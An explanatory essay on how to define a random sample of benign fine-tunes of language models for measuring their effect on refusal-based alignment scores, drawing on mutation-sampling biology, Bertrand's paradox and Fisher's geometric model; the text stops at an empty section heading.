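# Defining the sampling distribution of random benign fine-tunes

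## Fine-tuning, mutation and the need for a definition of random

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one kind of work. A hospital might fine-tune a general chatbot on clinical notes, and a law firm might do the same with contracts. Most people who do this are probably not thinking about the model's safety, but their changes may still affect it. We can ask whether an ordinary, well-meant fine-tune tends to make a model behave worse, better, or neither. Answering that requires choosing a collection of fine-tunes to measure, and the answer may change with the collection.

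### From starting model to fine-tune

A language model is a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers first set the parameters by training the model on an enormous amount of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon. The resulting aligned model is the starting model.

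A fine-tune begins with a dataset of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers somebody wants. The training program takes a small batch of them and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model finds the wanted answers improbable. It then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would raise the loss and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient, and the program moves each parameter a little way against it:

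θ_new = θ_old − η · g

Here θ stands for all the parameters, g for the gradient on the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the result is a changed model, called a fine-tune. Training on a dataset about contract law can disturb the model's refusals, even though nothing in the procedure refers to refusals or honesty, because the parameters that help produce a refusal also help produce an answer about contracts.

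Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and adds a correction to some of the model's matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Prompt-based methods also freeze the original parameters, and train only a short sequence of vectors placed before the user's text.

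The recipe is everything in a training run except the data and the seed. It includes the method, the learning rate, the number of passes through the dataset and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of the run, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of a LoRA adapter. Two runs with the same data and recipe but different seeds generally end at different parameters, and the two models may behave differently.

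### Scoring alignment

Alignment is, loosely, the extent to which a model behaves as it should, above all by avoiding harm. Researchers usually measure it by sending the model a list of harmful requests. A person or, more often, another model judges whether each reply is a refusal, and the score is the percentage of requests refused. The alignment effect of a fine-tune is its score minus the starting model's. If the starting model refuses 96 of 100 requests and the fine-tune refuses 91, the alignment effect is −5 percentage points.

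Measuring the refusal rate on harmful requests takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it leaves out a lot. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even if it also refuses harmless requests, such as how to kill a wasp. A model that training has damaged so badly that it produces gibberish may also score well, depending on the judge. The refusal rate also doesn't measure whether a model tells the truth, flatters its users, or behaves well over a long tool-use task in which no single step looks like a harmful request. A finding that fine-tuning "harms alignment" will often mean only that the fine-tuned model refuses fewer harmful requests.

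### The mutation term

One reason to want the average effect of a fine-tune comes from evolutionary thinking. People copy AI models, alter the copies, keep some and drop others. That gives a population with inheritance, variation and selection, and one can ask whether its alignment will rise or fall over time. The Price equation, a standard identity in evolutionary theory, splits the change in the population's average score into two parts:

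change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is a model's alignment score, w is the number of copies and derivatives it leaves behind (a derivative being any published model made from another), w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference between those descendants and the model itself. The covariance term is selection, which is positive if better-aligned models leave more descendants. The other term is mutation, which is essentially an average effect on alignment. If that effect is negative, selection has to offset it just to keep the population's average alignment from falling. If it is zero or positive, even weak selection for alignment would be enough to raise the average.

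The sign of the mutation term matters a good deal, and it depends on which fine-tunes the modeller counts. If the modeller starts with only fine-tunes on ordinary office tasks, adding models trained specifically to stop refusing will lower the average, and adding models trained to be safer will raise it. The literature has no standard definition of a random fine-tune that would settle which ones to count, and the relevant measurements come from studies made for other purposes. Biologists have had the same problem for much longer.

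### How biologists sample mutations

The distribution of fitness effects describes how often new mutations help or hurt an organism, and by how much. With growth rate as the measure of fitness, the effect of a single mutation is

s = (growth rate of mutant − growth rate of ancestor) / growth rate of ancestor

which has much the same form as an alignment effect: the descendant's score compared with the ancestor's. Nobody can make every possible mutation and test it. What biologists do instead is specify a way of collecting mutations, and a random mutation is then, in practice, whatever that procedure delivers. They have three main procedures, and each leaves something out.

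**Mutation accumulation lines.** Biologists split one ancestor into many separate lines and repeatedly reduce each line to one or a few individuals. An individual without rivals passes on its mutations whether they help or not. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, did this with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every 24 hours they took the colony closest to a pre-marked spot on the plate and spread it on a fresh plate, so that they couldn't favour healthy-looking colonies. They sequenced the genomes, picked out bacteria with a single new mutation and measured how fast each grew compared with its ancestor. They counted effects as neutral if they were within 5% of zero in rich broth, or within 2.5% in a poorer medium, because measurement error alone could produce effects that small. Sorting fine-tunes into harmful and beneficial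 ones also requires a range that counts as neutral, called a neutral band.

Lethal mutations never enter such a sample, because a dead cell can't found a colony. Older experiments also measured the fitness of whole lines without knowing how many mutations each line carried. *Inferring the distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* (Böndel, Kraemer and colleagues, 2019) explains that this makes the mutation rate and the size of the effects hard to separate. A few bad mutations can produce the same decline as many slightly bad ones.

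The more awkward problem is that selection never quite stops. Biologists can separate flies or worms every generation, but a bacterium has to multiply into a visible colony before they can transfer it, and the faster-dividing cells come to make up more of that colony. Researchers had long known this but assumed the effect was negligible. Wahl and Agashe (2022) calculated its size in *Selection bias in mutation accumulation* and found that it can substantially distort both the estimated mutation rate and the distribution of fitness effects.

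A simplified calculation makes their result less surprising. Suppose cells double freely for G generations, and a mutant with advantage s doubles 1 + s times while the others double once. A mutant that arises t generations before the end leaves 2^(st) times as many descendants as a neutral one would. The ancestry of a randomly chosen cell runs through G divisions, and the mutation could have happened at any of them with equal probability, so one averages the factor over t and gets

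(2^(sG) − 1) / (sG · ln 2)

Sane and colleagues estimate that a day's growth on a plate takes about 27 generations. With G = 27, a mutation that speeds up growth by 10% appears in the sample 2.9 times as often as a neutral one, and a mutation that slows growth by 10% appears 0.45 times as often. If one in ten new mutations were beneficial and the rest harmful, all with effects of that size, about 42% of the mutations in the sample would be beneficial. With effects of 2%, about 14% would be beneficial.

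Wahl and Agashe also supply a correction that gives less weight to the beneficial mutations in the sample and more to the harmful ones. In simulations, where they knew the true distribution, the correction recovered it over a wide range of scenarios. For *E. coli* on agar plates, it lowered their estimate of the share of beneficial mutations from 40% to as low as 5.8%, according to *Peek-a-boo, I SAW you!*, a plain-language account from Agashe's institute, NCBS.

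Other groups have also seen accumulation lines do better than expected. Mahilkar, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments*, had noticed that 10 of their 22 *E. coli* lines grew faster than the ancestor after 40 transfers, which is odd if most mutations are harmful. They simulated a growing colony and found roughly 20% to 33% too many beneficial mutations, depending on the colony's size, although their abstract gives a factor of almost two. In *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer of Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the average fitness of the lines rose, probably because selection favored cells that could survive in colonies that had stopped growing.

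A much larger dataset supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Selection bias in colony-based microbial mutation accumulation lines*, a 2026 preprint, combines 10,856 mutations from microbial experiments. Mutations that change a protein are 7.7% less common in this dataset than mutations that leave it unchanged, a shortage that selection would produce. None of 40 earlier published tests had found a significant shortage. The figure is provisional because most of the underlying studies did not account for some types of mutation being more common than others. The preprint's simulations also leave open whether crowding on a surface makes the bias stronger or weaker than in well-mixed liquid, the condition that existing corrections assume. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the bias exists, but its size in any given experiment is much less certain.

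Fine-tunes can be filtered in a similar way before outsiders measure them. For example, a developer may train ten versions, test them and release the one that behaves best.

**Induced mutagenesis.** Spontaneous mutations accumulate slowly, so biologists often induce them with chemicals, radiation, or transposable elements, which are pieces of DNA that insert themselves into the genome. But each agent causes some kinds of mutation more than others. Ultraviolet light, for example, tends to alter stretches of DNA where the base thymine repeats (Merlin 2010, *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*). The sample will therefore contain few of the naturally occurring kinds that the chosen agent seldom causes. Yeast lines treated with a chemical mutagen show a different spread of fitness from lines left to mutate on their own. Other teams engineer changes into one chosen gene, so their samples include no mutations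 from the rest of the genome.

The 2025 *E. coli* experiment illustrates how much the mix of mutation types can matter. A single-letter change in DNA can swap a base for a chemically similar one (a transition) or a dissimilar one (a transversion). Sane and colleagues deleted DNA repair genes to make strains whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, and collected about 100 single mutations from each. After correcting for selection inside colonies, they found up to ten times as many beneficial mutations in the transversion-heavy strains as in the transition-heavy ones. They propose that ordinary *E. coli* is biased towards transitions and has already acquired many of the beneficial ones, while many beneficial transversions remain untried.

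*Shifts in mutation spectra enhance access to beneficial mutations* (Sane, Diwan and colleagues, 2023) had found a smaller difference. Across 16 environments, 36% of mutations were beneficial in one such repair-deficient strain, compared with 28% in the ordinary strain, again after correction. Not every shift in the mix has an effect. In the 2025 data, reversing a different bias, between mutations that add the bases G and C and mutations that remove them, made no detectable difference.

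**Inference from living populations.** Biologists sequence individuals from a population, rather than making or collecting new mutations, and count how common each genetic variant is. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so biologists can estimate how harmful they are by comparing them with variants at sites in the genome where changes presumably do not matter. These mutations arose naturally and have faced natural conditions, which a laboratory cannot fully reproduce. But selection has already filtered them. Strongly harmful mutations disappear before anyone samples them, and strongly beneficial ones spread to every individual, so they no longer appear as variation. According to Böndel and colleagues' 2019 paper, the method only works for effects not much larger than one divided by the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation).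 In a population of a million, that means effects of around one part in a million.

The estimates from these procedures differ widely. *The distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* (Böndel, Samuels and colleagues, 2022) reports that analyses of natural variation suggest at most a few percent of mutations are advantageous, whereas about half were advantageous in the study's laboratory cultures of a single-celled green alga. Besides the sampling, the organism and the simple laboratory environment may account for some of that gap.

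Even a fixed sample does not pin the number down. In the 2019 study, Böndel and colleagues crossed six accumulation lines of the alga with their unmutated ancestor, measured the growth of 1,526 offspring lines and estimated the effects of 386 mutations. The share of mutations that increase growth depends on the shape they assumed for the distribution:

| Assumed distribution of effects | Share of mutations that increase growth |
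|---|---|
| Three fixed values: one negative, one zero, one positive | 5% |
| Continuous, with gains and losses of the same average size | 48% |
| Continuous, with gains and losses of different average sizes | 84% |

The data best support the last of these. But most of the 84% are tiny gains, averaging 0.2%, while the losses average 0.9%. Multiplying the shares by the average sizes gives a mean effect of about +0.03%, practically zero. Among mutations that change growth by more than 1% in either direction, only about one in six is an improvement. Based on this one experiment, the answer to "Do mutations mostly help?" could be yes or no, depending on where the neutral band lies and whether one counts mutations or averages their effects.

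### What "random" means

None of these procedures gives every mutation an equal chance, but biologists don't require that to call mutation random. They mean that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be beneficial. The classic evidence is Luria and Delbrück's experiment with bacteria and a virus that kills them. Resistant mutants arose at random times during growth, not in response to the virus (Alsalamah, 2026, *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance*).

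This is compatible with a very uneven process. Merlin notes that biologists knew by the middle of the twentieth century that some sites in a genome mutate at least ten times as often as others. They also did not think that mutations were equally likely to help or hurt, and R. A. Fisher had shown mathematically that small changes are more likely to help than large ones. Classical population genetics did often assume that mutation is equally likely in every direction, but evidence has since overturned that assumption, according to the 2026 review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*.

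The weaker sense of "random" has also been the subject of some dispute. Stress can raise mutation rates, so mutations may occur more often when an organism could use them, and the biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb have argued that some of these mutations are not random. Merlin replies that a mutation still counts as chance unless a process produces it specifically because it would be adaptive, and producing more mutations of every kind under stress is not such a process.

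Applied to AI, this definition would count a fine-tune as random if nobody chose it for its effect on alignment, even if they chose it for another purpose. The law firm's fine-tune qualifies because the firm wants a model that is good at contracts, and any change in the refusal rate is a by-product. Training a model to stop refusing, or to refuse more reliably, is a directed change. The definition doesn't require all datasets to be equally likely.

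Biologists have it easier in one respect. Cells make copying errors on their own, at rates an experimenter can at least try to estimate, so a sampling procedure can be compared with a process that already exists. Fine-tunes have no such natural rate, because a person, or a program acting for a person, picks the starting model, dataset and recipe for each one. Anyone who wants to draw a fine-tune at random has to decide how often each possible model, dataset and recipe should come up.

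## What must be specified before a fine-tune can be drawn at random

### The four inputs and the filter

It helps to write those decisions in symbols. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to work out which published models descend from which. They write a fine-tune as

θ′ = FT(θ, D, c)

where θ stands for the starting model's parameters, D for the dataset and c for the training configuration, meaning the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the dataset). They have no term for the seed, which also affects the result. With M for the starting model, R for the recipe and S for the seed, a fine-tune F is

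F = FT(M, D, R, S)

The four inputs together determine the fine-tuned model, apart from small rounding differences on parallel hardware. So the randomness in "a random fine-tune" has to come from how one picks the inputs. The formula doesn't cover merging, which combines the parameters of two or more models. Ogawa and colleagues also exclude merging, because a merged model has more than one parent.

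An ensemble is a probability distribution over the four inputs together, followed by a filter. One can build the distribution in steps, reading the vertical bar as "given":

P(M, D, R, S) = P(M) · P(D | M) · P(R | M, D) · P(S)

Drawing a fine-tune at random means picking a starting model, then a dataset that somebody might use with it, then a recipe that suits both, then a seed. The steps depend on one another because people don't combine models, datasets and recipes freely. A hobbyist with one graphics card can't run full fine-tuning on a very large model and will probably use LoRA. A dataset of 200 examples usually gets more epochs than a dataset of two million. Drawing each input independently would produce many combinations that nobody runs.

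The filter is a yes-or-no rule. The sampler draws a combination, discards it if the rule gives "no", and draws again. Combinations that pass keep their relative probabilities, scaled up so that they sum to one. A benign filter would at least remove datasets written to break a model's refusals. A filter can also use the finished model, for instance to drop runs that failed to learn their task. But if it uses the alignment score, the filter itself affects the measured share of harmful fine-tunes. For example, rejecting every fine-tune that scores lower than its starting model makes that share zero by construction.

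Parts of such an ensemble already exist, because people who tune models often try recipes at random and keep the best one. According to the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), they typically draw each setting independently and uniformly, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives such a distribution for fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The learning rate runs from 0.000005 to 0.0001, the number of epochs from 2 to 10, and the seed is any whole number from 0 to about 2.1 billion. This distribution covers R and S, but it doesn't specify how often each starting model or dataset should come up. Its ranges are also meant for finding recipes that perform well rather than for describing the recipes people use.

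### Harmful share, mean and tails

With z for the alignment score, as in the Price equation, the alignment effect is Δ = z(F) − z(M). If the neutral band runs from −b to b, then

harmful share = P(Δ < −b)

beneficial share = P(Δ > b)

mean effect = E(Δ)

Measurement noise can make the band wide. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and a model refuses about 90% of them. The random choice of requests gives that score a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 95% band extends roughly 8 points either way. With 1,000 requests, it extends about 2.6 points. Giving both models the same requests narrows the band somewhat, but the earlier example's drop from 96 refusals in 100 to 91 could still easily be noise.

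Other sources of error are harder to quantify. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that judge models may disagree about the same reply, and that generation settings can change how harmful replies are. Researchers also usually run each experiment only once because of the cost, so they can't tell how much of an effect comes from the seed.

Even without any noise, the mean and the harmful share can point in opposite directions. Here are two invented ensembles, with a neutral band of 1 point either way:

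| Ensemble | Alignment effects | Harmful share | Beneficial share | Mean effect | Share losing more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% lose 2 points, 30% gain 10 | 70% | 30% | +1.6 | 0% |
| B | 80% gain 2 points, 20% lose 20 | 20% | 80% | −2.4 | 20% |

Most fine-tunes in A are harmful, but the average change is an improvement. The reverse is true in B. Widening the neutral band to 3 points removes this conflict because the 2-point changes then count as neutral, which leaves A with no harmful fine-tunes and B with no beneficial ones.

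The number to report depends on how it will be used. The mutation term in the Price equation uses the mean. A company about to fine-tune one model may care more about the harmful share, since that is its chance of ending up with a worse model. Someone worried about rare disasters needs the tails of the distribution, where the largest losses and gains are. The last column of the table is only a rough measure of these.

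### When sampling weights decide the majority

Suppose we divide an ensemble into strata, such as one for each training method. Stratum k has sampling weight p_k, and the sampling weights sum to one. Its harmful share is h_k. A harmful fine-tune has to come from some stratum, so the overall harmful share H adds up the chances of drawing each stratum and then drawing a harmful fine-tune within it:

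H = p_1 h_1 + p_2 h_2 + … + p_n h_n

This is an average of the strata's harmful shares, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The beneficial share and the mean effect are averaged across strata in the same way.

If the harmful share is above one half in every stratum, the overall share is too, whatever the sampling weights are, so a researcher who finds this doesn't have to defend a particular choice of weights among those strata. But if the share is above one half in some strata and below it in others, the choice of weights alone can put the overall share above or below one half.

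For example, imagine that 20% of LoRA fine-tunes and 70% of full fine-tunes are harmful. If p is the sampling weight of full fine-tuning,

H = 0.2 (1 − p) + 0.7 p = 0.2 + 0.5 p

Most fine-tunes in the ensemble are harmful when p is above 0.6. The harmful share is 45% when the ensemble is split equally between the two methods, and 60% when 80% of it is full fine-tunes. Two researchers could agree on every measurement of both methods and still disagree about whether most fine-tunes do harm, if they chose different values of p.

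Filters can have the same effect indirectly. At p = 0.7, the harmful share is 55%. A filter that drops models that have become worse at general tasks, for example, might pass 90% of the LoRA fine-tunes and 50% of the full fine-tunes. If it removes harmful and harmless models at the same rate within each method, full fine-tunes make up 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.27), or about 56%, of what remains. The overall harmful share then falls to 48%, although the harmful share within each method is unchanged.

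### Why "uniform" does not settle it

A natural response is to apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when we know of no reason to favour one over another. This works well for a die, but less well for a quantity that varies continuously, because each exact value gets probability zero. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, explains that we must instead assign equal probabilities to equal-sized sets of values, such as intervals of equal length. But this requires a way of measuring size, which the principle doesn't supply.

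The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. Take a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it, and draw a chord at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side? The answer depends on how one draws it:

- Pick a point on the circle and a random direction from it. Long chords fall inside the 60-degree corner of a triangle at that point, out of 180 degrees, so the probability is 1/3.
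- Pick a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord at right angles. The chord is long if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is long if the point lies in a central circle with half the radius, which covers 1/4 of the area.

Each procedure is uniform over some quantity. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1, not just these three, is consistent with the principle of indifference, which here requires only that rotating the circle make no difference.

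The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version with less geometry. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube has a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if side lengths are uniformly distributed and 1/8 if volumes are, even though a cube with a side of half a foot is the same cube as one with a volume of one eighth of a cubic foot.

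Learning rates raise the same problem. Suppose they run from 0.000001 to 0.001, everything else is fixed, and a fine-tune is harmful only if its learning rate is above 0.0001. Sampling the learning rate uniformly gives a harmful share of

(0.001 − 0.0001) / (0.001 − 0.000001) ≈ 90%

Log-uniform sampling gives each tenfold step the same probability. The range has three such steps: 0.000001 to 0.00001, 0.00001 to 0.0001, and 0.0001 to 0.001. Only the last is harmful, so one third of draws are harmful. With the same model and threshold, the harmful share is a large majority or a clear minority, depending on whether sampling is even over the values or over their logarithms.

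Researchers use both uniform and log-uniform sampling. *PyHopper* (2022) describes a program for tuning models that samples uniformly by default, and warns that uniform sampling favours large values when a range covers several orders of magnitude. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) samples learning rates log-uniformly. So does *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), over exactly the range in this example, for the language model DeBERTaV3.

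Agreeing on log-uniform sampling still wouldn't be enough, because the endpoints matter as well:

| Sampling rule | Range of learning rates | Share above 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 90% |
| Log-uniform | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 33% |
| Uniform in 1 / learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.9% |
| Log-uniform, range from the GLUE experiments | 0.000005 to 0.0001 | 0% |
| Log-uniform, range from an example in the 2024 survey | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 75% |

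The ranges in the last two rows come from work on other models, where a learning rate of 0.0001 may have a quite different effect. They still show how much a reasonable-looking choice of endpoints can change the result.

The sharp threshold is invented, but learning rates do affect safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Before training, the judge model rated 0.3% of replies to harmful requests as highly harmful. After training at a learning rate of 0.00002, the figure was 16% to 24%, depending on the batch size (the number of examples per step). At 0.00005 it was 32% to 46%. The figure rose for all eight combinations of learning rate and batch size, so the choice of sampling weights among them would have changed the mean considerably but not the direction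 of the result.

There is also no obviously neutral learning rate. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame much of the damage from harmless datasets on poor training settings. They reduced unsafe responses from a starting rate of 16% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps better. An ensemble of fine-tunes with similarly careful settings would look safer than the usual experiments. *DataRx* (2026) gives a reason to favor a higher learning rate, which generally produced better accuracy on the task, the goal of most people fine-tuning a model. It also suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used conservative learning rates and safer starting models.

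### Whether symmetry or maximum entropy can choose

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1973) argued that Bertrand's question has a single right answer. He agreed that our intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable, but proposed applying indifference to whole problems instead. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so if there is a definite answer, it can't depend on either.

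Indifference to size is a strong requirement. For a circle of radius 1, it leaves only distributions in which the chord's midpoint lies within distance x of the centre with probability x^q, for some positive number q. A long chord has its midpoint within distance 1/2 of the centre, so the probability of drawing one is (1/2)^q. Jaynes imagined throwing long straws at the floor and moving the circle slightly under them. The distribution stays the same only if q = 1, which makes the probability of a long chord 1/2. He and a colleague threw broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the results of 128 successful throws closely matched this prediction.

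Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that the choice to throw straws had already determined the answer. If one instead throws darts and makes each dart the midpoint of a chord, moving the circle leaves the dart where it is. Requiring that the circle's position not matter then gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4. Drory also balanced a stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall. It fell across the circle 363 times in 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords (34%) were long, close to the predicted 1/3. He concludes that symmetry can help find the distribution once we have specified the procedure, but can't determine which procedure to use.

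The learning rate is probably the best case for symmetry among the parts of a recipe. If we had no idea of its natural scale, multiplying every learning rate by a constant a should leave the distribution p(η) unchanged:

p(η) = a · p(aη)

The solution is p(η) proportional to 1/η, which is log-uniform sampling. This is an argument for one third over 90%. But the total probability is infinite unless we cut the range off at both ends, and the symmetry doesn't determine the cutoffs. We also aren't ignorant of the scale, because developers know that a very high learning rate wrecks a model and a very low one barely changes it.

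Maximum entropy is the other common proposal. Among all the distributions compatible with what we know, it selects the one with the largest entropy,

−Σ p_i log p_i

which is, roughly, the most spread out. For a finite list with no further information, the result is equal probabilities. For a continuous quantity, one first has to say which distribution counts as perfectly spread out, and without further information maximum entropy just returns it. If we start from uniform learning rates we get 90% back, and if we start from log-uniform ones we get one third.

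Finite lists have a problem too, because somebody has to decide what counts as one item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an objection by Fine that indifference gives different probabilities when we combine or subdivide the alternatives. In the invented LoRA example, equal sampling weights for the two methods gave a harmful share of 45%. If we keep the same models but list LoRA at ranks 8, 16 and 32 as three separate methods, full fine-tuning gets only a quarter of the draws and the harmful share falls to 32.5%. If we instead list full fine-tuning with three different optimisers as three methods and LoRA as one, the harmful share rises to 57.5%.

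A distribution over datasets is harder to specify. Each possible dataset is a finite text, but there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have the same positive probability. Maximum entropy therefore needs an outside constraint, and there is no general theory for choosing one. If we fix the average length, all texts of the same length get equal probability, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Symmetry doesn't help much either. Shuffling the examples leaves a dataset essentially the same, so different orders should get equal probability, but this doesn't determine how often to draw medical rather than legal datasets. Symmetry is more useful for parameter noise, which involves no dataset.

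Jaynes acknowledged that he could not see how to apply the method to some problems, including a mixture of wine and water in unknown proportions. He also wrote that having no reason to prefer one event to another is "not enough to make them occur equally often". His prediction about the straws worked because nobody can throw a straw precisely enough to favour one small circle over its neighbour. A developer, by contrast, can set a learning rate exactly and usually has a reason for the choice.

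Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014) argue in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* that Bertrand's question has a unique answer if one states it unambiguously and applies indifference at the level where the randomisation happens. In fine-tuning, that level is the seed. A seed labels a stream of computer-generated random numbers, and nobody can tell from two labels which will give the better-aligned model. Sampling seeds uniformly therefore seems reasonable, even though many programmers use 42. People choose starting models, datasets and recipes by copying a setting from a tutorial, keeping a program's default, or trying several and keeping the best. For these, one must either count how often people use each option or choose sampling weights and defend them.

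## How the starting model, the size of the change and the score tilt the balance

Even if everyone agrees on the sampling weights, the harmful share still depends on how good the starting model is, how far the fine-tunes move it, and what the score rewards. Fisher's result about small and large mutations comes from a simple model that shows the first two effects.

### Fisher's geometric model

In the model Fisher published in 1930, an organism has n traits, such as body size and beak length, and is represented by a point in n-dimensional space. Its fitness falls with distance from another point, the optimum. The organism starts at distance d from the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction, and helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

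If θ is the angle between the step and the straight line to the optimum, the law of cosines gives

(new distance)² = d² + r² − 2dr · cos θ

The new distance is below d when cos θ is greater than r / (2d). In two dimensions many directions satisfy this. In a hundred dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the one that matters, and mutations that point straight at the optimum become extremely rare, as *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) notes. For large n, cos θ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, so

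chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / (2d))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, explain that for large n the formula also holds if each trait changes by its own normally distributed amount, which is now the customary way to draw the steps. With 100 traits, it gives:

| Distance to optimum (d) | Step length (r) | Chance of improvement |
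|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0 | any | 0% |

The step r and the distance d enter the formula only as the ratio r/d, so halving the distance lowers the chance as much as doubling the step. The chance stays below one half, however small the step.

However, the squared distance grows by r² on average wherever the organism starts, because cos θ averages zero. In the usual version of the model, log fitness falls with the squared distance, so the mean effect is negative and is the same for well-adapted and badly adapted organisms. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, adds that the spread of effects increases with distance. A worse start makes improvements more common and larger, but it also makes the losses larger.

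Some evidence suggests that changes are more likely to help when the starting point is worse. Tenaillon cites work on viruses that infect bacteria, in which up to 20% of mutations were beneficial in very unfit clones, while the fittest clones had no detectable beneficial mutations. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found a similar pattern when language models rewrote their own instructions, starting from a single sentence. On a question-classification task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites were improvements. Across the paper's settings, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would have replaced. The experiment changed no parameters, so it supports the general idea but not any specific number for fine-tuning.

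### What carries over to trained models

We can't apply the formula directly to a language model. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) notes that the distance to an optimum is usually unknown in practice, and n is also unknown for a model's alignment. Fisher also left out the sampling distribution. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* notes that he discussed only the chance that a mutation of a given size helps, not how likely each mutation is. In fine-tuning, the size of the change depends on the dataset and recipe, so an ensemble with more long runs at high learning rates will generally contain larger changes.

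The lesson about good starting models probably carries over, since a model near the best possible score has few ways to improve. (The theorem about parameter noise in the next section assumes an optimal starting model, so it already includes this lesson.) The other assumptions are less likely to hold.

Fisher assumed a single optimum, but on a refusal test every model that refuses all the harmful requests gets the top score, however it behaves elsewhere. There may also be several separate peaks. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to language models and scored them on reasoning tasks. The small models were near local peaks of accuracy, while the large ones had many better models close by. This is hard to reconcile with reading n as the number of parameters, because more dimensions should make improvement rarer if the noise per parameter and the distance to the optimum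 stay the same.

He also assumed that a step of a given length matters equally in every direction. In a language model, a few directions seem to account for most of the effect. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a very restricted adapter that adds one constant vector per layer, the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, its average accuracy was 74.6%, against 74.5% for an ordinary LoRA adapter. On one of the models, it needed about 40,000 trainable numbers instead of 9.2 million. The tasks tested knowledge and reasoning, so the results don't show which directions matter for alignment, but they suggest that the parameter count greatly overstates the relevant n.

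The assumption of undirected steps is the most doubtful. A gradient gives every step a direction, although a direction chosen for contract law might still be random with respect to alignment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They trained copies of a model on harmful examples and another copy on preferences for safe answers, and recorded which way the parameters moved. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked its movement along those directions. It moved steadily in the harmful directions and hardly at all in the safe one. Some of this may come from the method, because the harmful directions and the fine-tune both used training on example answers, while the safe direction used a different kind of training. But the model's safety score did fall, from about 5 to below 1.

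Even a slight lean makes a large difference in Fisher's model. Suppose cos θ averages −0.1 instead of zero, which is only about 6 degrees past a right angle. With n = 100, cos θ varies so little around its average that about 84% of steps now point away from the optimum. If d = 1, the chance that a step of 0.02 helps is then

1 − Φ(10 × (0.01 + 0.1)) ≈ 14%

instead of 46%. An equally slight lean towards the optimum makes it 82%. For small steps, then, the direction matters much more than the length, and a majority of beneficial fine-tunes becomes possible.

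The length of a run still matters, though perhaps less smoothly than Fisher's formula implies. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the safety score fell only from 5 to 4 during the early, rapid part of the drift, then collapsed even though the drift was slowing. They take this as support for a safety basin, a region around the starting model within which moderate changes do little damage. If they are right, an ensemble of short runs could lie mostly inside the neutral band, while an ensemble of longer runs on the same data could be mostly harmful.

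### Ceiling effects

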